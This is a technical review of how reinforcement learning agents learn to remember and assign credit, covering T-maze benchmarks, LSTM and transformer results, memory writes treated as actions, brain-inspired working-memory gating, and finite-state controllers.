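In the passive maze, the agent starts at the sign and the junction is T − 1 moves away, which leaves one step for the turn. The agent loses 1/(T − 1) for every step on which it is behind schedule, and the correct turn earns 1. It can earn 1 in total with memory and 0.5 on average without it. The memory length is T because the turn depends on the first observation. The credit assignment length is 1 because a wrong move in the corridor or a wrong turn lowers the reward immediately. This short credit assignment length depends on the penalties. Ni and colleagues put the length at T for Bakker's maze, which has no penalty for walking backwards.

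In the active maze, the sign is one step to the left of the start, and the junction is to the right. The schedule leaves time for an agent to read the sign without penalty. An agent that skips the sign isn't penalized either, because it reaches the junction two steps early and can wait there. Both agents therefore receive zero reward for the first T − 1 steps. On the last step, the agent that read the sign can earn 1, while the other earns ½ on average, so the first move has a credit assignment length of T.

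The third task is a version of the game Catch, where the agent has to catch falling balls. The agent can always see everything it needs to act, so it needs no memory, but it gets a single reward for all its catches at the end, so even the first catch isn't rewarded until step T. The theorem's bound is loose here. The reward memory length is T because the final reward depends on every earlier catch, but those catches add the same amount whatever the agent does now, so they don't affect its choice.

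The fourth task is a passive T-maze where the sign, the agent's position and the time are always in view. It needs neither ability.

| Task | Policy memory | Reward memory | Transition memory | Credit assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | T | T | T | 1 |
| Active T-maze | T | T | T | T |
| Catch with one final reward | 1 | T | 1 | T |
| T-maze with everything in view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

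### What the agents could do in 2023

Ni and colleagues then trained some agents with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores and forgets, and others with a small transformer based on GPT-2. Both kinds of agent learned the mazes with a neural-network form of Q-learning and trained on sequences as long as the whole episode. The researchers did ten training runs for each setting.

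In the passive maze, the transformers succeeded at every length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTMs began to falter at 250 steps, where they earned less than the 0.5 that an agent can earn without memory. In the active maze, both networks failed at 250 steps. The transformers did better than the LSTMs at around 100 steps, and extra layers helped them only at lengths up to about 100.

Moving the sign by one step barely changes what the agent has to remember. A transformer that can use a sign from 1,500 steps ago should be able to use one from 250 steps ago. The agents in the active maze also earned more than zero, so they were reaching the junction. But they hadn't learned to make the first move to the left, the only action whose benefit takes the whole episode to appear.

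The results were less clear on harder versions of the tasks, where the agent sees images. In one, the agent sees a colour, spends most of the episode collecting apples and then must choose the matching square from three. When more than 120 steps separated the colour from the choice, the transformers chose correctly only slightly more often than the LSTMs, and both were close to the one-in-three rate expected from guessing. The apples supplied a growing share of the reward as episodes got longer, which weakened the incentive to remember the colour. In the image-based test of credit assignment, the agent has to pick up a key early on to open a door at the end. Both networks struggled at 250 steps, as they had in the active maze.

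Ni and colleagues concluded that transformers improve long-term memory but not long-term credit assignment. However, the failure in the active maze may also partly reflect a shortage of useful experience. The agents explored by acting at random, less and less often over the first tenth of training and then about once per episode. At T = 250, an agent that preferred to start by moving right would from then on move left first in only about one episode in 1,000 (1/250 × 1/4), and training lasted 4,000 episodes. The agent could replay its early experience, but it moved so randomly in those episodes that it would rarely have read the sign and still reached the junction on time. It could therefore reach the junction often but seldom with the sign in memory.

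### What the lengths leave out

A memory length measures how far back the agent must look. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for the number of bits the agent must remember or the effect of noisy observations.

How much an agent must remember can matter more than how far back it must look. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026), agents had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order, which requires looking back only about 20 steps. An LSTM repeated the whole sequence correctly 91% of the time, and a GRU, a simpler gated network, did so 90% of the time. Two newer designs, RetNet and Mamba-2, almost never did.

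Memories based on complex numbers also made more difference when the agent had a lot to keep track of. A simple recurrent network multiplies its memory state by the same matrix at every step. If each multiplication shrinks part of the state to 95% of its size, only about 2% of that part is left after 75 steps. If each multiplication enlarges the state, the numbers grow without limit. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, used unitary matrices, which rotate a vector of complex numbers without changing its length.

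In a T-maze with a 75-step corridor, their networks earned about the same reward as an ordinary GRU. In the smaller of two RockSample tasks, where the agent must keep track of several rocks, the best of them earned about twice as much as the GRU. Two of the three designs also did far better than the GRU in Craftax, a survival game, when the agent's inventory was hidden, while the third made no progress.

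The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the complex numbers. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues tuned the new networks for most tasks and trained them on longer stretches of experience, while the GRU kept the benchmark's existing settings. They also couldn't reproduce the benchmark's published Craftax results. Still, the new networks evidently had an advantage on other tasks, but not on carrying one bit for 75 steps.

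Memory length also counts every observation in between, even if the agent needs only a few of them. In *Beyond Sliding Windows*, Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) trained agents to choose which observations to discard from a small store. After training in a passive maze of length 16, the agents needed to hold only two observations, the sign and the current one, even when tested in a maze of length one million. Two observations are also enough in an active maze with no time limit, where an agent can wander for longer than any fixed window covers.

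Whether a task requires long-term memory also depends on how much history the agent can process at once. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) calls recall short-term if the event lies within that span and long-term if it lies further back. By this definition, the transformers that solved the 1,500-step maze used short-term memory, because their window covered the whole episode. An LSTM takes in one step at a time, so it needs long-term memory even in a short maze. The experiment therefore compared transformers that still had the sign in their input with LSTMs that had to store it in their internal state.

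Credit assignment length is also incomplete, since it doesn't account for random rewards along the way. Suppose the first action adds 1 to the final reward, and each of the next 99 steps gives a reward of +1 or −1 at random. The credit assignment length is 100 with or without these random rewards. But they give the return a standard deviation of about 10, so the agent needs about 200 episodes with each first action before the difference of 1 equals one standard error.

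### When the memory has to change

In the ordinary T-maze, an agent can store the sign in memory and never update it. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) joined several T-mazes end to end in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. Each corridor begins with a new sign that makes the previous one obsolete, and every turn has an immediate reward. Adding corridors therefore doesn't increase how long the agent must remember a sign or how far back it must assign credit.

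It did make the task much harder for most of the agents. The table gives the share of episodes that they completed when each corridor had a random length of up to 10:

| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

FFM (Fast and Forgetful Memory) lets old information fade over time, and SHM (Stable Hadamard Memory) learns which parts of its memory to strengthen or weaken. GTrXL is a transformer that keeps a cache of earlier results. When every corridor had length 10, FFM completed both three and five corridors every time. Its fading apparently worked when new signs came at regular intervals but not when the timing varied.

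Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its forget gate, which learns from the input when to erase stored information. Their comparison of recurrent networks supports this. A network without gates handled only a few of the changes in maze size, a GRU handled more, and the LSTM handled the most.

The scores for the other designs are harder to interpret. GTrXL did little better than guessing with one corridor, so its later failures aren't evidence of a specific difficulty with replacing a memory. That result also contrasts with the transformers' success in the passive maze of Ni and colleagues, although the transformer design, learning algorithm and rewards all differed. FFM scored 0.00 with three corridors, below the 1 in 8 expected from guessing at each junction, so relying on an outdated sign can't have been its only problem. The size of the errors is also uncertain,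 because the paper describes ten runs per setting but reports some standard errors as high as 0.31. Ten success rates between 0 and 1 can't produce a standard error above 0.17.

A second task required agents to replace some memories and keep others. The agent had to fetch cubes of named colours on a grid while the other cubes occasionally jumped to new places, and it saw the colours only at certain moments. No agent succeeded with three cubes. With a single cube and nothing to replace, the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time and the other three designs succeeded every time. The LSTM is therefore not the best memory in general, even though it led in the mazes.

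### Rewards, exploration and memory

An agent can't learn to remember something it never comes across. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested how this affects different types of memory by adding an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a simple grid, their main bonus is roughly 1/(N + ρ), where N is the number of times the agent has already made the same observation in the current episode and ρ is a small constant. They tried six networks, one of them memoryless, on three tasks, with ten runs for each combination.

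The bonus made almost no difference to repeating the ten symbols, because the agent sees them all whatever it does. It helped much more in MemoryS13, where the agent has to look at an object near the start and later choose the matching one at a junction. Without the bonus, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents chose correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. With it, they succeeded 92%, 98% and 91% of the time.

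Ni and colleagues describe this kind of maze as having the same structure as their active T-maze. The networks could evidently remember the object once they had learned to look at it. The bonus led them to look more often and also rewarded them immediately for exploring, so the result doesn't show whether they had previously lacked experience or been unable to assign credit across the delay. MemoryS13 is also much smaller than the mazes the transformers failed to solve in 2023. By Ni and colleagues' estimate for such mazes, its credit assignment length is at most 39.

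In the third task, MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so it should remember where it went wrong. Malegaonkar and colleagues also varied the rewards. The table shows success rates without and with the bonus for the LSTM and for Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design:

| Reward | LSTM | LSTM with bonus | Gated DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet with bonus |
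|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal only | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Also for progress along the path | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Also for re-entering known squares | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| At the goal, minus a cost for leaving the path | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

When the only reward was at the goal, the two networks performed almost equally poorly. Adding the bonus produced a large difference between them, because both agents saw more of the path but only the agent with memory could make much use of it. The memoryless agent's success rate fell from 0.06 to nearly zero.

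The extra rewards for progress and for re-entering known squares are about equally frequent, but only the rewards for progress help. Frequent rewards therefore help only if they favour the actions that the agent needs to learn, which in Ni and colleagues' terms means shortening the credit assignment length.

The penalty for leaving the path doesn't change the best policy, because an agent that remembers the path can avoid the penalty. Yet without the bonus, every network learned to stay on known safe squares until time ran out. Exploring brought immediate penalties, but what the agent would learn from it didn't help until much later.

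### Whether the two demands are independent

The two lengths can vary separately across tasks, as the four examples show. Cherepanov and colleagues treat memory and credit assignment as one ability because both connect events that are far apart in time. This is reasonable for classifying agents by how long a gap they can handle, but it hides the contrast between the two T-mazes, where moving the sign by one step reduced the transformers' limit from at least 1,500 steps to less than 250.

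Memory and credit assignment are harder to separate for an agent that is still learning. The passive maze has a credit assignment length of 1 only because the definition counts moves but not memory writes. If keeping or discarding an observation is itself an action, as it is for the agents of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, discarding the sign at the start doesn't affect the reward until the turn. The maze's credit assignment length is then also T.

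Ni and colleagues' transformers avoided this problem because their context window kept every observation. They had to learn which observation to use, but not which one to store, and attention connected the final turn directly to the first observation. *Memo* (2025) gives a similar explanation for its results in a T-maze with a corridor of 2,000 squares.

A recurrent network may also retain information without learning to. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent part of a network at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. In one task, the agent saw one bit, followed by a series of zeros, and then had to report the bit. A frozen GRU did this perfectly after delays of up to 128 steps, the same as a trained one. Another design, the linear recurrent unit, did so up to 256 steps when frozen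 and 512 when trained. Across 18 more varied tasks, the frozen linear recurrent unit averaged 0.464 and the trained one 0.458, while the frozen GRU kept 89% of the trained GRU's score.

In these networks, the agent only has to learn from reward how to read the bit out, not how to store it. The string of zeros is an easy test, however, because it contains no other information that could displace the bit from memory. An agent that must select a few facts from many varied observations benefits more from learning what to store.

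Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, measured the benefit of having a memory separately from the benefit of passing the learning signal back through it. Their simulated quadrotor had to follow a moving target without sensing its own velocity. With no memory, its error was 107% higher than that of the full system. With a memory that the learning signal couldn't pass back through, its error was 34% higher. Most of the benefit came from having past observations available, but passing the signal back through the memory also helped. The learner could calculate exactly how each action affected later errors, which most agents can't do.

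Extra information about what to remember can also make credit assignment easier. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) describes training on expert demonstrations with marks that link an earlier observation to the later decision that depends on it. The marks gave a transformer connections that a learner with only rewards has to discover, and helped it with long-term credit assignment.

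In the active maze, credit assignment also depends on memory. Strauss and colleagues call learning which observations to seek out the observation credit assignment problem, and cite the transformers' failure in this maze as an example. Stepping left to read the sign helps only if the agent later uses what it read. If k and u are again the probabilities that it keeps the sign's direction and then follows its memory, reading the sign raises the expected reward by ku/2. That is ½ for an agent that has mastered both skills, but only 0.005 if k and u are both 0.1. At that stage, even perfect credit assignment would give the agent almost no incentive to step left, and if it stops doing so, it gets no more practice at remembering the sign.

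## Learning when to write to memory

People often make up for an unreliable memory by changing what they will see later. They write shopping lists, or leave a book by the door so they'll take it to work. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave learning agents the same option.

The agent has a few bits of memory. At each step it sees these bits along with its current observation, and it has extra actions that set or clear them. It learns a memoryless policy for this enlarged problem. The policy uses only the current input, but that input includes whatever the agent wrote earlier. If there are enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the enlarged problem can do as well as the best history-based policy for the original one. Because writing to memory is an action, a later reward can make it more or less likely.

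An agent can write to memory in a separate step or at the same time as it moves. If it chooses a move and a complete memory setting together, n bits of memory multiply the number of actions by 2ⁿ, so four moves and five bits make 128 actions. Peshkin and colleagues gave each write its own step, which adds only a few actions but delays the agent. They point out that a learner can correct for the delay by not discounting rewards for the time those steps take.

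### A cart with one bit

The main test was a cart on a track with five locations. The cart starts empty at the left end, called Unload. It has to drive to the right end, called Load, and return to Unload for a reward, which ends the trial. The three locations in between look the same, and the cart can't sense whether it is loaded. In the middle of the track, it should therefore go right when empty and left when loaded, even though its observations are the same in both cases.

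A cart that always goes the same way in the middle never finishes. One that chooses at random there takes 16 moves on average in each direction, or 32 for a round trip that needs only 8. One bit of memory solves the problem, because the cart can go right while the bit is set, clear it at Load, and then go left until it reaches Unload. The best trial took 9 steps, as 8 moves and one write would require.

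Peshkin and colleagues compared Sarsa(λ) with λ = 1, which learns from full returns, and a simplified version of Baird and Moore's VAPS (value and policy search). VAPS can give weight both to making the value estimates consistent with each other and to increasing the reward, but it worked on the cart only when nearly all the weight was on reward. Similarly, Sarsa(λ) did best with λ = 1.

The two algorithms performed about equally well over 50 runs of 1,000 trials. Most runs settled on 9 steps, although a few reached 9 and then got worse. Both algorithms also learned McCallum's M-shaped maze easily with one bit of memory.

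A second version of the task separated them. It had two loading locations, and the cart received a punishment instead of a reward if it loaded at the wrong one. VAPS consistently came close to the best policy, but Sarsa did not. The difference lies in how each algorithm assigns blame. VAPS adjusts a choice in proportion to

(times the agent made the choice) − (times its policy would be expected to make it)

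Suppose the cart makes the right choice at some point 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. If it makes the right choice once, the difference is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and if it makes the wrong one once, the difference is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. After a punished trial, the exploratory mistake therefore gets nine times as much blame as the routine choice. Sarsa blames every choice along the way equally, including correct writes and moves. Peshkin and colleagues designed this version to expose that weakness, so it shows that Sarsa can fail this way but not how often it would.

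### The chicken-and-egg problem

The cart has to remember its bit for only a few steps. Longer delays cause the same difficulty as in the T-maze, where storing the sign and following it are each useless without the other. Todd, Niv and Cohen call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Learning to use Working Memory in Partially Observable Environments through Dopaminergic Reinforcement* (2008).

One approach uses a memory made of slots, each holding one past observation. At every step, the agent either keeps what is in a slot or replaces it with the current observation. If an agent with one slot makes this choice by coin flip and L = 10, it still has the sign in memory at the T-maze junction in 1 run in 2,048, the same rate as before.

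On those rare runs, the slot always indicates the correct turn, but the agent hasn't learned to follow it. The agent reaches the junction with "sign pointing left" in memory about once in 4,096 runs. If it needs 20 such visits to learn which way to turn, it needs about 82,000 runs. Until then, it has no reason to store the sign more often.

Ordinary exploration is enough when an agent can see the state, because it only has to try the correct action there and notice the reward. With the wrong memory, the agent can't tell the two situations apart, so it can try the correct turn many times without learning when to use it. Todd and colleagues consider this more insidious than the usual exploration problem.

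Extra slots don't help much. Four slots with independent coin flips would raise the chance that at least one still holds the sign when the agent reaches the junction from 1 in 2,048 to about 1 in 512. The agent would also have many more combinations of slot contents to learn about.

### Gates for working memory

Todd and colleagues took the idea of slots from neuroscience. Working memory is the information a person holds in mind briefly while doing a task, and researchers widely believe that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps maintain it. Gating models explain how the brain might learn when to update working memory. In the first ones, from around 2000, a burst of the chemical messenger dopamine triggered the replacement of a single memory's entire contents. Dopamine was a natural candidate for this signal because its bursts and dips resemble temporal-difference errors.

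O'Reilly and Frank's 2006 model, described in *Making Working Memory Work*, had several memory elements that could update separately. It treated an update as a kind of action controlled by the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that also help select movements. But the model combined several kinds of learning with complex network dynamics, which made it hard to tell what reinforcement learning contributed. Its learning signal also differed from the standard temporal-difference error.

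Todd and colleagues reduced the model to three kinds of component. A critic estimates the value of the agent's internal state, meaning its current observation and the contents of its slots. A motor actor chooses the agent's visible action, and each slot has a gating actor that chooses whether to keep or replace its contents. One step works as follows:

1. The motor actor and all the gating actors make their choices from the same internal state.
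2. The environment returns a reward and a new observation, and the slots update.
3. The critic calculates the temporal-difference error from the reward and its estimates for the old and new internal states.
4. This one error updates the critic and every actor, with eligibility traces passing part of it back to earlier choices.

They tested the model on 12-AX, a task O'Reilly and Frank had used as a benchmark. The agent sees a stream of the symbols 1, 2, A, B, C, X, Y and Z and answers each one with L or R. The answer to an X is R if the latest digit was 1 and the latest of the letters A, B and C was A. The answer to a Y is R if the latest digit was 2 and the latest of those letters was B. The answer in every other case is L. In the sequence 1, A, X, B, X, A, X, the correct answers to the three Xs are R, L and R.

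The agent needs one memory slot for the digit and another for the letter, and it has to keep the digit while the letter changes. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer to an X or Y, 0.25 for any other correct answer, and 0 for a mistake.

Across 40 runs of 20 million steps each, the model learned the best policy only when λ was strictly between 0 and 1, and it did best with fairly high values. At λ = 0, it did only slightly better than the best policy without memory. As λ fell, the time it took to reach 300 correct trials in a row rose rapidly. This may be because traces fade faster at lower λ. With the model's discount factor of 0.94, a gating choice made ten steps before an error gets about 0.19 of the credit or blame for it at λ = 0.9, but only 0.0005 at λ = 0.5. The trace also matters because the critic's estimates are unreliable until the memory slots hold useful information,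 so bootstrapping from those estimates spreads the kind of error that aliasing causes.

The result contradicted earlier claims that temporal-difference learning couldn't solve 12-AX. But performance was worse at λ = 1 than at λ = 0, whereas Peshkin and colleagues had found λ = 1 best for Sarsa. Todd and colleagues attribute this to their agent changing its policy at every step, so that the rewards that reach an old choice through a long trace come partly from policies the agent adopted later. The cart's policy search changed its policy only at the end of a trial.

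### Is small working memory a limit on learning?

Todd and colleagues also compared their model's failures with people's. In an experiment that Cleeremans and McClelland published in 1991, participants saw a long series of letters and responded to each one as quickly as they could. Hidden rules generated the series, except that a random letter replaced the correct one 15% of the time. People usually reported no knowledge of the rules, but with practice they responded faster to letters that obeyed them.

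Their reaction times showed that they became sensitive to sequences of two and three letters but not to sequences of four, even after 60,000 letters. For example, the letters that can follow XTVX differ from those that can follow PTVX, but people didn't respond as though they had learned this.

The model had two memory slots and earned a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. Todd and colleagues measured its sensitivity by comparing its choices after pairs of sequences that differed only in the first letter. Like the participants, the model gradually learned to use sequences of two and three letters but failed with four. The results match only in their general pattern, because the human measure was reaction time and the model's was the probability of choosing a particular letter.

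A third slot made no difference. Three slots could have held the P, T and V that precede the current X in PTVX, so a lack of space can't explain the failure. The coin-flip argument doesn't seem sufficient either, because an untrained gate would still hold the P at the final X one time in eight, which would happen often in a long training run. Another obstacle may be that more recent letters are usually more useful, so the gates learn to replace an old letter before the agent has learned how to use it.

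In another simulation, Todd and colleagues varied the number of slots and averaged the reward over training runs of 1 to 10 million steps. The benefit of each extra slot soon diminished. The agent has to learn values and choices for each internal state, and with six letters and n slots there are about 6ⁿ⁺¹ states, which is 216 for two slots, 7,776 for four and 363 million for ten.

People can hold about four items in working memory. Todd and colleagues suggested that the reason may be a limit on learning rather than storage, because a brain with many more independent slots might take too long to learn to use them. But their model treats every combination of contents as unrelated. A learner that can apply what it knows about one combination to similar ones would need less training for each slot. Todd and colleagues acknowledge that the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary. Even the shortest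 training runs in the capacity simulation were more than 16 times as long as the human experiment.

*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2025) developed the idea with a more detailed model of the same brain areas. The network can learn to store several items in the same group of simulated neurons, which lets it hold more items but less precisely. Reward and the task's demands determine how much it does this. The strategy also depends on a sufficient range of dopamine signals, which suggested a new explanation for working-memory difficulties in Parkinson's disease, ADHD and schizophrenia. Soni and Frank concluded that the limit on capacity is computational rather than anatomical.

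That agrees with Todd and colleagues' main suggestion but weakens the idea that memory has a fixed number of separate slots. In both cases, the evidence is a simulation that reproduces human limits. This shows that a learning problem could produce these limits, but other explanations could account for the same behaviour.

### Records of events that never happened

The agent can set or clear the cart's bit at any time, whatever has happened, whereas a slot can hold only something the agent has observed.

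Suppose the cart learns by one-step Q-learning with γ = 0.9, and has so far followed the best policy. The three middle locations share their estimates. With the bit showing "loaded", the estimate for going left settles at 0.83. With the bit showing "empty", the estimate for going right settles at 0.51, because the reward is further away. If the empty cart then tries changing the bit to "loaded" on its way to Load, the one-step update credits this write with 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.75, more than the 0.51 for continuing right. The cart therefore learns to set the bit to "loaded" while it is empty and turn back, so it reaches Unload with nothing to deliver.

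Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) identified this problem in *The Act of Remembering*. They wanted to know why so few researchers had pursued memory writes as actions in the two decades after Peshkin and colleagues' work. In their example, an agent on a grid has to reach a cookie, but an invisible force usually pushes it down when it tries to go up. A button turns the force off. One bit is enough to record whether the agent has pressed the button, but the agent can write "force off" without pressing it. The false record appears to take the agent from a poor situation to a good one without penalty.

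These deceptive routes, which they call non-Markovian shortcuts, can also arise when the memory stores real events. In one of their tasks, every observation is the same, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for taking actions 1, 2 and 3 in order. It can store its latest action. At the start, when its memory is empty, the correct first action is worth γ². Taking action 2 first and storing it is worth nothing, because it breaks the sequence. But it leaves the same memory as a correct second step, and from that memory action 3 appears to earn 1. One-step updates therefore give the mistake a value of γ, which is higher than γ².

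Q-learning in this task kept switching between the best policy and one that earned no reward. It was even less stable with two freely writable bits, which allow more such shortcuts. As in Whitehead and Ballard's corridor, longer returns help because the agent sees the consequences of writing a false record before it credits the write. In the cookie task, a learner that looked 20 steps ahead did far better than one that looked 5 ahead.

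Toro Icarte and colleagues addressed this by restricting what the agent can write. At each step, it can either add its current observation to a small store or leave the store unchanged. When the store is full, a new item replaces the oldest. A second version stores the agent's action along with the observation. Neither version lets the agent record something that didn't happen. The agent also has only two memory options at each step, however large the store, whereas ten freely writable bits would give it 1,024 possible settings to choose from.

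In the cookie task, a store that held one observation worked better than either a writable bit or a fixed window of the same size. Toro Icarte and colleagues then trained larger agents with PPO, with 30 runs for each combination of task and memory. In their hallway mazes, agents with a store of six observations solved the tasks, while agents with an LSTM did no better than random. In two small grid tasks designed to test memory, agents with a store of three items learned reliably, but about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor policies. On ordinary processors, training with a store of observations was between 1.06 and 9.85 times as fast as training with an LSTM, because the learner didn't have to pass a signal back through the history.

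Results in two Atari games were mixed. When the agents saw one frame at a time, a store of three observations matched a three-frame window in Pong and beat an LSTM in Seaquest. The version that also stored actions did poorly with PPO but worked with another learning algorithm.

An agent that stores only raw observations needs more memory for some tasks because it can't combine them. In Parity Check, one bit is enough if the agent records the first colour and changes the bit when the second colour requires it, but an agent that stores raw observations needs room for both colours. If a task depends on a long count or many weak clues, its memory may have to be very large.

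An accurate memory doesn't guarantee good learning either. In a variation of the three-action task, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave an idealised learner the exact value of every action and let it improve its policy in small steps. With a one-item store, the learner still settled on an inferior policy, even though one item was enough for the best policy. A larger store solved the problem in that task, but they proved that no number of freely writable bits guarantees success in general.

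### Choosing what to discard

A memory that always drops its oldest item can lose the sign if the agent adds too many later observations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues add each new observation automatically and let the agent choose which of the items already in memory to drop. To keep the sign in the T-maze, an agent with two memory slots has to fill the empty slot first and then replace the old corridor observation each time a new one arrives.

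Choosing at random would make this very difficult to learn. In a maze of length 16, the agent has to make 15 correct choices in a row to reach the junction with the sign still in memory, and the chance of doing that at random is about 1 in 33,000. The agents learned to solve the maze even though they trained for only a million steps, or about 62,500 runs, in which random choices would have kept the sign in memory up to the junction only about twice.

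The likely reason is that the choices aren't independent. Once an agent holds the sign and a corridor observation, its memory is the same on every square, so one preference governs all the remaining choices. If the probability of a correct choice rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of getting all 15 right rises from 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 5. The policy also still worked in a maze of length one million because the agent had learned a rule for corridor squares in general.

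The delay still made learning harder. Nangue Tasse and colleagues counted the steps on which the sign was missing from memory, and separated failures to store it from failures to keep it. These errors increased with the length of the maze when memory size was fixed, and decreased when the agent had more memory.

The method also worked on tasks that require storing more than one fact. In one maze, the correct goal depends on a combination of two cues, as in Parity Check, and the agent needs to hold three observations. In a robot-arm task, the target's position changed every 50 steps and was visible only for the first two steps after each change. An agent that could hold four observations did better than one with a window of 50, and it could still reach the target after a delay of a million steps.

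Nangue Tasse and colleagues offer two theoretical guarantees, but the experiments are more convincing. Under the first guarantee, if an algorithm that learns from full returns finds the best policy with a long enough window, it will also do so with the smallest sufficient store. This is hard to reconcile with Toro Icarte and colleagues' idealised learner, which got stuck despite having exact values and a sufficient store, although it used a different rule for replacing items.

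The second guarantee, which covers bootstrapping, requires all histories that share a memory state to have the same value. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say this is true of many goal-reaching tasks, including their mazes. But discounting breaks the condition in the corridor, where squares at different distances from the junction share a memory state. In their example with three corridor squares, the memory state that holds the sign gets an average of the values γ, γ² and γ³. This averaging doesn't change which policy is best, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

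### Memory states that start out alike

An agent that can write freely may also receive no learning signal. This happens in finite-state controllers, where the agent has a fixed set of memory states and learns the probability of each move between them and of each action in each state. At the start of training, the memory states have no meaning, and a natural choice is to make all the probabilities nearly equal.

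The T-maze shows why this causes trouble. Take a controller with two memory states, 0 and 1, and define three differences:

- d is how much more likely the agent is to enter state 1 after a left-pointing sign than after a right-pointing one.
- ρ is how much more likely it is to be in state 1 after a corridor step if it was in state 1 before the step than if it was in state 0.
- r is how much more likely it is to turn left at the junction in state 1 than in state 0.

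Each corridor square multiplies the remaining trace of the sign by ρ, so the expected reward is

½ + ½dρᴸr

This is the earlier formula for storing and using the cue, with the storing split into L + 1 steps. If all the probabilities are equal, d, ρ and r are all 0. Changing any one of them leaves the product at 0, so the policy gradient, which measures how expected reward responds to small changes in each setting, is 0. Small random differences barely help, since with all three at 0.1 and L = 10, the memory adds only 5 × 10⁻¹³ to the expected reward.

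Aberdeen and Baxter (2002) proved more generally, in *Scalable Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs*, that the gradient for every memory setting is zero if the next memory state doesn't depend on the present one and actions don't depend on the memory state. One update to the action probabilities may break these conditions. Under slightly stricter conditions, the controller never learns to use its memory.

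Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, had noticed the same problem in a version of the cart task. Two memory states are enough to solve the task, but a controller whose probabilities are all equal is at what they describe as a very unstable local optimum. They avoided this by always starting the controller in the same memory state. On the cart task, they also tried a search that ruled out whole groups of controllers at a time, which was clearly faster than using gradients. But the search requires a model of the environment, and finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard.

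Aberdeen and Baxter's solution was to use more memory states but allow only a few moves from each. In a controller with 20 states, for example, each state might lead to only three others, chosen at random. Different histories then usually lead the agent through different memory states, even before it has learned anything. Its memory therefore contains some information about the past that it can start learning to act on.

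They tested this on a task called Heaven/Hell, where the agent has to visit a signpost to find out which of two directions leads to a reward. Like the active T-maze, it requires the agent to fetch information and then remember it. Three memory states would be enough in theory, but the controllers had 20. The table shows the average reward per 100 steps over ten runs. One algorithm calculated the gradient from a model of the task, while the other estimated it from experience:

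| Controller | Gradient from a model | Gradient from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Any state can follow any other | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Three possible next states | 9.01 | 6.49 |
| Best possible | 9.09 | 9.09 |

With the restricted controllers, all ten runs that used a model learned to reach the reward regularly, as did eight of the ten that learned from experience. When any state could follow any other, no run succeeded, even with a model. The calculated gradients were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, so noisy experience didn't cause the failure. Noise still added a lot of computation, since each gradient estimated from experience required ten million steps.

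### Learning the writes and the actions together

Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) returned to the approach with neural networks in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*. One network gives the probability of each next memory state, based on the old memory state, the last action and the new observation. The other gives the probability of each action in the new memory state. After each episode, the learner adds up, over all steps,

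(rewards from this step onward) × (gradient of log-probability of the write + gradient of log-probability of the action)

The learner therefore treats the write and the action in the same way, making both more probable if high rewards follow the step. The environment's probabilities don't appear in the formula, because they don't depend on the networks' settings. The method therefore works without a model of the environment, even if the environment's behaviour depends on the whole history.

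Kar and colleagues compared this with two methods that train the memory to predict future observations and rewards. The five tasks included McCallum's M-shaped maze, a simulated medical treatment and a pole-balancing task where the agent sensed only velocities. With memories of similar size, the method that learned directly from reward did better on all five tasks, over ten runs each. This supports McCallum's view that agents should learn what to remember in order to gain reward rather than to predict. But the tasks were small, and none tested in isolation whether an agent could remember one cue through a long delay.

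They also proved that the gradient shrinks towards zero as training continues. But the gradient is already zero in a controller whose memory states are all alike, so this guarantee doesn't distinguish a good policy from that starting point. The bound also grows quickly with episode length. In long training runs, if episodes become twice as long, about 128 times as many are needed to keep the bound constant, although actual learning may be much faster than the bound suggests.

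The method's learning curves fluctuated widely, especially in the mazes. A write affects the reward only through later actions, and the agent could have taken the same actions with different memory contents. The return from a single episode is therefore a noisy measure of how useful each write was.

Aberdeen and Baxter had reduced this noise by not sampling the writes. The agent knows the probabilities of its own memory moves, so it can keep a probability for every memory state instead of picking one. It then averages its action probabilities over all the memory states. The learner can calculate how a small change to any memory setting would alter that average, and it carries this calculation forward at each step.

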